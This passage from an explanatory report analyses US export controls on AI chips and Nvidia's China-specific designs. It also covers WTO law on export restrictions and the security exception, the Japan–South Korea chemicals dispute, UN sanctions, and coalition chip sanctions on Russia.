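The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The die measures 814 mm², so the density is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4. The H100's TPP is more than three times the upper limit, and its density alone would put it in the upper level.

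The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, is a cut-down H100. Published specifications give it 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so on a die of the same size its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. Both figures are well below the limits of the upper level. The H20 also avoids the first test of the lower level, because its TPP is below 2,400, though by only 1.3%, and the second, because its density is below 3.2.

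The rule leaves almost no alternative to this design. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays below a density of 3.2 only if its die is larger than 2,400 / 3.2 = 750 mm². A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, so the most powerful unrestricted chip is a very large die that performs far below what a die that size could. A designer could go above 2,400 only by keeping the density under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 mm² of silicon.

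BIS also extended the licence requirement for chips beyond China and Macau to countries where it feared diversion, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It presumed approval for most of these countries. But companies with headquarters in China faced the stricter policy wherever they operated, because BIS had learned that some bought chips through foreign subsidiaries or ran data centres abroad. BIS asked cloud providers how to control remote access to chips, but did not yet impose a general rule.

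The resulting rules were hard to follow, even for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, but BIS denied this. Six months after the 2023 revision, BIS had to publish corrections. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) admits that the revision had accidentally left EUV masks (the patterned plates used in EUV lithography) out of one control and had exempted some computers containing restricted chips from licence requirements for many countries.

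### Chips designed to fit the rule

The table compares Nvidia's data-centre chips with the two rules. The TPP and density figures are calculated from published specifications in the same way as those above.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Restricted by 2022 rule? | Restricted by 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
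| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 64 | No | No |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 64 | No | No |

Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both computing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could leave the computing power unchanged. The H800 had more than three times the rule's TPP limit. Slower connections hinder training, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 for about seven months before BIS changed the rule.

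After the change, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, each just under a different limit. The H20 has a TPP slightly below 2,400, the L20 a density slightly below 3.2 and the L2 a TPP slightly below 1,600. Nvidia also replaced its RTX 4090 gaming card in China with the RTX 4090D. The rule exempts chips not meant for data centres only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,280, and the RTX 4090D about 4,700.

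The 2023 rule had an effect even though Nvidia found a way to comply. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100, whereas a single H800 had matched it. A fixed limit also becomes stricter as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the gap between a chip at the limit and the best chip grows by a factor of about 4.3 every three years. They put the gap between restricted and unrestricted chips at 23.6 times, though a later policy change could cut it to about 3.5.

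The 2023 limits were weak because they measured only arithmetic performance. When a trained model writes an answer, it produces the text piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. Memory speed therefore often matters more for this work than calculation speed. Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the original H100, so it was much better at running models than its TPP suggests. The US government did not require a licence for it until 2025.

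Chinese chipmakers adapted to published limits too. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM, reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell outside the 2022 limit of 18 nm. BIS had not put the company on the Entity List, so it could keep buying American equipment.

Some critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service blame BIS for reacting slowly. Reacting faster would help, but designers can work out from any numerical limit what they may still sell. Officials could avoid this by judging each chip individually, but companies would then be unsure what is legal during the years it takes to design one. The 25-day notification procedure was a compromise, since it let BIS review chips just below the upper level before they shipped.

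### December 2024: memory and more machines

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of HBM to all of China. South Korean companies make most HBM, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover their output as well.

The control covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second from an area of roughly 115 mm², which is about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The control therefore covered all the HBM then in production. It applied to memory sold separately, mainly to keep it from Chinese accelerator makers such as Huawei. Memory already packaged with a permitted processor was exempt, and Nvidia went on selling the H20.

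The same package tightened the equipment controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS:

- added tools that make both advanced and older chips, as well as DUV equipment and techniques for exposing a layer several times, the usual substitute for EUV;
- extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with stricter terms for 16 Chinese organisations;
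- put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

BIS exempted countries whose own controls it considered close enough to American ones, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. This gave other governments a reason to copy US policy, because their companies would then need licenses from their own officials instead of from Washington.

BIS also removed three companies from a programme that let approved Chinese buyers receive certain goods without individual licences. One of them, AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, had stayed in the programme for more than two years after BIS began restricting parts for such companies.

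### National security or commercial rivalry

The US government's case for the controls rests on the military uses of computing. In 2021, a national commission on AI warned that a rival who overtook the United States in chips "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare" (quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2023). Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the new aim was to "maintain as large a lead as possible" (quoted in Goodwin, *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China’s Semiconductor Industry*, 2022).

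The day after the rule appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". She also said the measures broke the principle of fair competition and would hurt American companies.

American officials have given this charge some support. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called semiconductors "ground-zero" in the technological competition with China. The journal article treats the controls and $52.7 billion in support for the American chip industry as two halves of one strategy. BIS cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. BIS also wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips "indigenously" would be contrary to US national security, and did not limit this to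 chips for military use.

The controls seem unlikely to have been meant to enrich American companies, though, because they restricted those companies' sales. Nvidia could no longer sell its best products in one of its largest markets, and American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would take the business. BIS also exempted most consumer chips, which it would have had little reason to do if its only aim was to damage Chinese electronics companies.

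The two sides disagree most about civilian buyers. A Chinese hospital seeking an H100 faced the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese weapons laboratory. BIS argues that it cannot trust Chinese buyers' claims to be civilian, which is reasonable given its difficulties in inspecting licensed buyers there. But a policy of keeping the largest possible lead over a country must also hold back its civilian industry, whatever the motive. In December 2022 China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization, where the United States replied that they were a matter of national security.

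## 2019 to 2026: chip cut-offs under international law

A state may refuse to sell chips to another state unless it has promised otherwise. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, confirmed this default in June 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Most of the judgment concerns American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, but Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and banned all trade in May 1985. The court did not think these measures broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It held that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it.

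Nicaragua did have a treaty with the United States, signed in 1956, and it won its claim under that treaty. The treaty protected trade between the two countries but allowed measures "necessary" for essential security. The judges assessed whether the embargo was necessary and decided that it was not. They noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) has a looser clause, which covers action that a state itself "considers necessary", and governments have argued about that wording ever since.

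*Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar on Völkerrechtsblog, applies the same default to AI chips. The right to control exports comes from sovereignty, and international law limits it only modestly. For chips, most of the limits are in the GATT, which is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. China, the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Russia are all WTO members.

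### The ban on export restrictions

Article XI of the GATT forbids governments from imposing "prohibitions or restrictions" on exports to other members through quotas, "export licences or other measures". It allows export taxes. The article's own exceptions cover cases such as food shortages, but not national security. Article I requires members to treat all other members' goods the same, including in export formalities.

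One of the leading cases on Article XI is about chips. In the 1980s Japan monitored its chip exports to calm American complaints about dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). The European Economic Community objected, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were an illegal restriction. In 1999 a WTO panel on Indian import rules went further and treated any licence that officials are free to refuse as a restriction. By that reasoning, an American licence that officials normally refuse is clearly a restriction.

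Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, is less sure, because no panel has decided whether a licence required for security reasons breaches Article XI. A panel on Chinese raw materials accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a measure that another GATT article justifies, provided officials do not have undefined discretion to refuse. The United States could therefore avoid a finding of breach if its controls fit the security exception, and nearly every argument about export controls eventually concerns that exception.

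### The security exception

Article XXI begins with the words "nothing in this Agreement", so it can excuse a breach of any GATT rule. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, read those words as leaving members a wide choice of instruments, export bans among them. The exception has these parts:

| Clause | What it allows | How it might apply to chips |
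|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withholding information whose disclosure a state considers contrary to its essential security interests | Refusing to tell a panel how intelligence agencies traced a buyer |
| (b)(i) | Action on fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium | Does not apply |
| (b)(ii) | Action on the arms trade, and on trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" | Refusing accelerators that would reach an army |
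| (b)(iii) | Action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | Cutting off a country that has invaded its neighbour |
| (c) | Action to carry out UN Charter duties on peace and security | Refusing chips to North Korea |

All of clause (b) covers action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

Governments avoided testing the security exception for decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about the American export licences that CoCom was about to coordinate among the allies. It argued that the United States was restricting anything that added to "war potential", which could mean nearly all of modern industry, although the exception referred only to military establishments. The other members declined to examine whether the licences broke Article I, turned directly to the security exception and rejected the complaint by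 17 votes to 1. When Nicaragua took the 1985 embargo to the GATT, the United States agreed to a panel only on condition that it would not judge the American security defence.

### What the panels decided from 2019

The first real test came from Ukraine. After the conflict of 2014, Russia restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia told the WTO panel that it had no power to examine a security measure. The panel disagreed, and in April 2019 it worked through clause (b)(iii) in steps:

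1. The panel itself decides whether a war or emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. An emergency means something like armed conflict, acute tension or general instability. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count.
2. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain them.
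3. The state also decides what action is necessary. The panel asks only whether the action could plausibly protect the interest.

Russia lost its argument about jurisdiction but won the case because it passed every step of the panel's test. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records that WTO members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019.

The plausibility test is weak, but a state can fail it. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, and excused measures that made it hard for a Qatari broadcaster to hire Saudi lawyers. The panel did not excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes, because the panel saw no link between tolerating piracy and fighting terrorism.

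In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in two sets of cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Hong Kong had challenged a rule requiring its goods to be labelled "China". The metals panels found that general concerns about military supply and domestic industry did not amount to an emergency. The Hong Kong panel required a situation "of the utmost gravity", meaning a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and did not find one. IELP Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) suggests that the United States had relied on the emergency clause, (b)(iii), somewhat grudgingly in the Hong Kong case because it had no better option. The rulings made that clause harder to use in long rivalries where the two sides keep trading. Clause (b)(ii), which fits chips better, has not yet been tested in a WTO dispute.

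The United States rejects this kind of review altogether. In the metals case, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued that every state has an inherent right to protect its security, that Article XXI reflects that right, and that members never agreed to "subject the exercise of this right to legal review". In the Russian case, American lawyers also argued that a panel has no legal criteria for judging what a state considers essential. A practical argument for the same position is that a government which believes its security is at stake will not change course because three trade specialists in Geneva disagree, so a ruling mainly damages the WTO.

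Ukraine answered in 2019 that the accused state would then decide its own case. The metals tariffs show why that matters, since they applied to Norway, a NATO ally. The wording supports the United States' view that a state may decide for itself whether an action is necessary. It gives less support to letting the state also decide whether there is a war, because the three situations in clause (b) would then not limit the exception. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) finds that the drafting history and earlier GATT practice do not make the exception entirely self-judging either.

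### Japan, South Korea and three chemicals

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export rules for hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays. The rules took effect three days later. Exporters had been able to ship the chemicals under bulk licences, which cover many sales for up to three years. They now needed an individual licence for each contract and had to give details of the product and its final user. According to the Japanese export control body CISTEC, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations that August.

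Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) said that it could no longer rely on a relationship of trust with Seoul and that it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the goods. It did not publish the cases. BSS's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019), an AFP report from the day of the announcement, connects the move to a dispute over forced labour during the Second World War. South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them, and Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. Hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons, so controlling it could have a legitimate purpose, but the timing makes retaliation hard to rule out. South Korea saw the move as retaliation. It moved to take Japan off its own list of trusted countries and announced that it would end an agreement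 on sharing military intelligence, a decision it later suspended.

Japan never banned the exports, and METI issued the first individual licence on 8 August 2019. Approval for liquid hydrogen fluoride took longer. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reports that officials demanded the kind of paperwork they use for countries under UN arms embargoes, and did not let the Japanese producer Stella Chemifa ship it until November.

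*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compares Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of related products and its exports of the same chemicals to other countries, before and after July 2019. Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were 96.8% lower in the third quarter of 2019 than the comparison implied, and they were still depressed in 2021. South Korea bought more from Taiwan and the United States, and its total imports of the chemical changed little.

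The study found no clear drop for photoresist. This is weak evidence about the advanced product, because Japan had restricted only photoresist for EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in the same quarter, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped, which is consistent with buyers switching from ordinary photoresist to the EUV kind. Samsung was reportedly buying from a joint venture between the Belgian research centre IMEC and JSR, a Japanese company. JSR could thus supply Samsung from a plant outside Japan, and Japan had no rule like the American foreign direct product rule to stop it.

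The longer-term change was uneven, as South Korean trade figures in Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* show.

| Chemical | Main use | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Printing circuit patterns | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 42.9% | 33.3% |

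Nobody has shown that South Korean chip output fell as a result. The quantity of chips the country exported fell at the end of 2019, but world demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence inconclusive. According to another abstract of their study, on the site of the Japanese institute that sponsored it, they found that South Korean firms produced more domestically after the controls. A South Korean trade association concluded after a year that companies had avoided "setbacks in securing materials", according to The Korea Times (2020).

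Companies may have delayed investment in chipmaking equipment until they were sure of their chemical supplies. South Korea's imports of this equipment from the Netherlands were an estimated 98.6% below the comparison level in the third quarter of 2019. However, chipmakers buy few machines at very high prices, so imports can swing widely from quarter to quarter, and the weak memory market is another possible cause. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* draws on surveys of South Korean businesses to argue that uncertainty about the supply of specialised goods can worry companies a great deal, even if the trade is small and the goods keep arriving.

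The damage to Japanese suppliers is easier to see. Stella Chemifa's operating profit fell 88% in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier. Its customers also gained new local suppliers. Baek, Hayakawa and Park found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (2026) that listed South Korean firms able to make the restricted materials expanded their plants and sold more. They did not spend more on research, even with government subsidies, which suggests that much of the substitution used know-how the firms already had.

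South Korea took the dispute to the WTO in September 2019 as case DS590. It argued that individual licences were restrictions under Article XI and that Japan was treating it worse than other buyers. The two governments held talks that October and November but did not settle. WTO members set up a panel on 29 July 2020, at a meeting described in Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*, but the panel never ruled. Japan's trade minister had told reporters that the measures complied with WTO rules. According to Jaffe, however, Japan filed no written answer to the complaint, so it never had to say whether it was relying on the security exception.

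Relations improved under a new South Korean president, and the two governments settled the case. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced on 16 March 2023 that Japan would restore bulk licences for the three chemicals, that South Korea's export controls had improved and that Seoul would withdraw its complaint. Seoul withdrew it the following week. The settlement ended a dispute that could have produced the first ruling on a security control over chipmaking materials.

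### China's complaint against the United States

China filed case DS615 on 12 December 2022, three days after the metals panels ruled against the United States. It objected to the October 2022 chip rule, the Entity List and the American export control system in general, and extended the complaint as the United States added controls, most recently in January 2025. The complaint cites Articles I and XI, as well as WTO agreements on services, investment and patents. The services claim concerns the rule against Americans helping advanced Chinese chip plants.

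China starts with a strong case under Article XI. The controls require licences that officials normally refuse, and panels have treated far milder licensing as a restriction. China's claim under Article I also looks simple, because the same chip needs no licence for a buyer in Japan. But no panel has applied Article I to export controls, and the 1949 vote suggests that governments never meant it to prevent them.

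Apart from arguing that no one may judge its use of Article XXI, the United States has two possible defences under the article. One is that there is an emergency under clause (b)(iii). This would be hard to prove after the 2022 rulings because the United States and China, despite their tense relationship, hold summits and trade on a huge scale.

Clause (b)(ii) is more promising. Accelerators are "other goods", and the clause covers trade that supplies a military even indirectly. The American rule states a military purpose, and Jaffe cites reporting that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban. He also draws on the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who proposes judging such cases by how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive it is and whether the states involved have military tensions. An H100 would rate highly on all three criteria, at least from the American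 point of view.

China can answer that the clause covers only trade "for the purpose of" supplying a military, and that a hospital or a video company buys chips for other purposes. If a chance of military use were enough, the exception would cover steel, lorries and most software. Czechoslovakia objected to such a broad reading in 1949. China also argues that the US controls have a commercial aim, citing American law, under which export controls serve US leadership in science and manufacturing. By China's count, the US control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

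Jaffe considers the dispute a close call. The American defence seems stronger for restrictions on the best accelerators and on buyers with military links than for a presumption against sales to a whole country. But a panel that followed the 2019 approach would leave the choice of measure largely to Washington, and would probably find it plausible that keeping chips from all Chinese buyers also keeps them from the army.

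No panel has heard these arguments, because China has not asked for one. Under WTO rules, China could have requested a panel from February 2023, 60 days after it requested talks. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, and according to Völkerrechtsblog, no panel had applied the GATT to AI chip controls by June 2026. The United States accepted the request for talks, let Taiwan join them and refused to let Russia join.

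China has reasons not to take the case further. While the complaint is open, China can, without risk, accuse the United States of breaking trade law. A ruling might adopt a broad reading of clause (b)(ii), or a narrow one that China's own export controls would then have to satisfy.

### Rulings without an appeal court

Even a clear Chinese victory would change little. A panel report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments, so by December 2019 it had too few members to hear appeals, and it now has none. A losing government can therefore keep a report from becoming binding by appealing it.

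The United States did this with the metals and Hong Kong reports in early 2023. Third World Network records that the metals panels had recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with WTO rules. Without adoption, the recommendation had no legal force and the complainants could not get permission to retaliate. Qatar and Saudi Arabia ended their dispute by agreement before members adopted the panel report in that case. The Russian case therefore produced the only adopted panel report on the security exception, according to Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*.

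Under a substitute arrangement from 2020, some members take appeals between themselves to arbitrators and accept the result. China, the European Union and Japan belong to it, but the United States does not. A European complaint about Chinese controls on materials could therefore end in a binding ruling, but a Chinese complaint about American controls on chips could do so only if the United States chose not to appeal.

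### When the Security Council orders a cut-off

A binding order from the UN Security Council reverses the default, and under the UN Charter a state's duty to obey it prevails over the state's other treaties. Clause (c) of the security exception likewise allows states to comply with such an order despite their obligations under trade law.

The broadest such order covering chips applies to North Korea. In December 2017, after a long-range missile test, the Council adopted Resolution 2397. Paragraph 7 requires all states to prevent the direct or indirect supply of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". HS stands for the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. Chapter 85 includes integrated circuits (8542) and simpler semiconductor devices (8541). Chapter 84 includes computers and chipmaking machines (8486). Makioka and Zhang use the same codes to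 follow the chip trade between Japan and South Korea.

Resolution 2397 covers integrated circuits, from AI accelerators to the ten-cent regulators on circuit boards. It defines "industrial machinery" by whole tariff chapters, with no performance limit, so the term includes a phone chip even though ordinary English would not. The paragraph's only exception is for spare parts that keep civilian passenger aircraft safe, and aid organisations have had to ask the Security Council's sanctions committee for exemptions for ordinary equipment. The same paragraph bans metals in chapters 72 to 83, which include gallium and germanium. It does not cover photoresist or hydrogen fluoride, which customs services classify as chemicals, although older UN lists for North Korea cover some chemicals. Because the ban is written in tariff codes, it also does not cover renting computing power over a network.

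Enforcement is up to each state. A UN panel of experts used to investigate breaches, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. The ban remains in force because ending it would take a new resolution.

The measures on Iran are much narrower. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 nuclear agreement and used a procedure called snapback, which restored six earlier resolutions on 28 September 2025. These forbid states to supply goods on international lists of nuclear and missile technology, and anything else that a supplying state determines could help Iran enrich uranium, reprocess nuclear fuel, work with heavy water or develop the means to deliver nuclear weapons. The lists include a few specialised electronic parts, such as radiation-hardened chips, but not chips in general. The UN ban would not normally cover a processor for an Iranian bank, though American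 sanctions would usually stop the sale. Russia and China, both possible suppliers, deny that snapback was valid, so they do not accept that the restored duties bind them.

The Council also required all states, in Resolution 1540 of 2004, to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the resolution does not require them to cut off any particular country.

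The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a UN Security Council decision, so the Council cannot order a chip cut-off against any of them. The states that sanctioned Russia in 2022 therefore had to rely on their own laws.

### Whether one state may regulate goods made in another

A state's right to refuse its own exports does not obviously include a right to stop a Taiwanese company from selling a Taiwanese chip to China. International lawyers generally accept that a state may make laws about conduct abroad if it has a real connection to that conduct, because one of its nationals is involved or because the conduct affects its territory or threatens its security. It may not enforce those laws in another country without that country's permission. To justify restricting the sale of the Taiwanese chip, the United States can cite its own security and the American technology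 in the plant.

European governments rejected the technology argument long before AI chips existed. In 1982, after Poland imposed martial law, President Reagan tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. His order applied to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The European Community replied that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the ban. The court found no accepted basis for the United States to forbid the sale. Reagan lifted the measures that November.

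The foreign direct product rule rests on a similar claim, and no international court has ruled on it. China argues in WTO dispute DS615 that the rule "compel[s]" other members to copy American controls. Article XI may support China's argument because it forbids restrictions on exports "of any product destined for" another member and does not expressly limit this to products leaving the restricting state. Jaffe leaves the question open.

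American enforcement is harder to challenge legally than the rule itself. The United States can put a company that disobeys on the Entity List and stop supplying it, without sending inspectors into a Taiwanese plant. The Nicaragua judgment would generally allow this in the absence of a treaty. Völkerrechtsblog argues that chip companies outside the United States comply because losing American software, machines and customers would cost them more than losing a Chinese order. The terms ZTE accepted in 2018 show how much such access can be worth.

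Governments can forbid their companies to obey foreign rules. The European Union has had a law of this kind since 1996, but it covers listed American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls. China adopted its own rules in January 2021. They put companies that need both the Chinese and American markets in a difficult position, but they cannot force an American supplier to ship chips to China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have the best claim to object, because the American rule restricts their companies. None has brought a case, and Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own controls instead.

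## 2022 to 2026: sanctions on Russia and its chip supply

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the next day vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. The UN General Assembly condemned it on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly cannot order sanctions. Governments instead cut Russia off from chips under their own laws. The United States did so on the day of the invasion and the European Union a day later, according to *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024). Britain also acted that month.

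The American rule required a licence for most chips, computers and telecommunications equipment, and BIS normally refused to grant one. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls of their own. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced its own controls within days and BIS added it to the list in early March.

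*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve members of the coalition: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition and counts 45 jurisdictions with sanctions of their own. American officials call their version the Global Export Controls Coalition. Casey would class it as plurilateral, meaning that a limited group of like-minded states acts together outside a body open to all.

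The members of the coalition sanctioning Russia control nearly every chokepoint in advanced chipmaking. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not join it, and all four trade heavily in electronics.

### Fifty goods ranked by military use

The controls cover thousands of products, far more than customs officers can check closely. In July 2023 BIS, working with Britain, the EU and Japan, published a list of 38 goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. It later added seven, and BIS's *Common High Priority List* now has 50. Exporters already needed a licence for these goods, but the list shows companies, banks and customs services which shipments to examine first.

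| Tier | Goods | Why they rank there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Guided weapons need them, Russia makes few, and few companies worldwide can supply them |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, passive electronic parts | Russia may make some but prefers coalition products |
| 3.A | Discrete parts such as transistors, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Weapons use them, but more countries supply them |
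| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Mechanical and other parts used in weapons |
| 4.A | Machines for making and testing electronics | Russia needs them to produce its own parts |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools | Weapons factories use them to cut precise metal parts |

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023) lists the four customs codes in Tier 1 as processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, and other integrated circuits. The codes cover chips of any performance level. A one-dollar controller suitable for a washing machine is in the same tier as a server processor costing thousands of dollars, because building a missile may depend more on the controller. The American rules for China instead single out the fastest chips.

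### Direct sales and foundry orders stop

Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland had been the coalition's largest exporters of these goods to Russia, and their sales collapsed in March 2022. South Korea and Taiwan continued to report substantial exports until early 2023. According to Hilgenstock and colleagues, the share of Russia's high-priority imports shipped by coalition countries fell from 50.9% in 2021 to 5.7% in 2023.

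Russian buyers seem to have stockpiled chips ahead of the sanctions. Before the war, most of their Tier 1 chips came through the Netherlands. These imports were about $20 million a month in 2021 but rose to $63 million that December, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026; CHP stands for "common high priority"). The increase suggests that, for chips, Chupilkin and colleagues are wrong to assume that the sanctions came too suddenly for anyone to stockpile.

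Russia's processor designers lost more than its importers. The Moscow companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, mainly for government computers, and TSMC made them in Taiwan on 28 nm and 16 nm processes. TSMC stopped supplying them soon after the American rule appeared. The designers could not simply move production to Russia, because Mikron, the country's leading chipmaker, could manufacture in volume only at about 90 nm, several generations behind. In May 2022 Britain also sanctioned MCST and Baikal, which cut them off from new designs by the British company Arm, whose processor cores Baikal used.

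Russian customers could still get American processors. Bilousova and colleagues found $351 million of high-priority goods from Intel and $174 million from AMD among Russia's imports in the first ten months of 2023. A trader can buy a standard processor in one country and resell it in another without the maker's knowledge. A Russian designer ordering its own chip from a foundry would have to get another company to pose as the customer, as Huawei later did.

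### How far imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. Researchers have nevertheless obtained records of individual customs transactions, which are fairly complete to the end of 2023. Hilgenstock and colleagues used such records, and their monthly figures give these averages for all 50 goods:

| Period | Average imports per month |
|---|---|
| January–September 2021 | $0.92 billion |
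| October–December 2021 | $1.65 billion |
| January–February 2022 | $0.97 billion |
| March–July 2022 | $0.59 billion |
| August–December 2022 | $1.09 billion |
| 2023 | $1.04 billion |

Russia imported $12.5 billion of these goods in 2023, including $2.3 billion of Tier 1 chips. Hilgenstock and colleagues put the total only 2% below the level before the invasion. That comparison may understate the recovery, because their baseline includes the buying rush of late 2021. Imports in 2023 were 13% higher in value compared with the first nine months of 2021.

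The rush also softened the initial shock. In the last quarter of 2021, Russia imported about $2.2 billion more than it would have at the earlier monthly rate, which in value more than covered the shortfall of about $1.6 billion from March to July 2022. The comparison is rough, since imports tend to rise at the end of the year anyway and a surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another.

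Bilousova and colleagues had found a slightly lower figure for 2023, 10% below the earlier level, using an older list of 45 goods and data to October. Imports under 485 narrower product codes that they considered critical to the arms industry were still down 28.8%, so the recovery was weaker outside the list that enforcers watched most closely.

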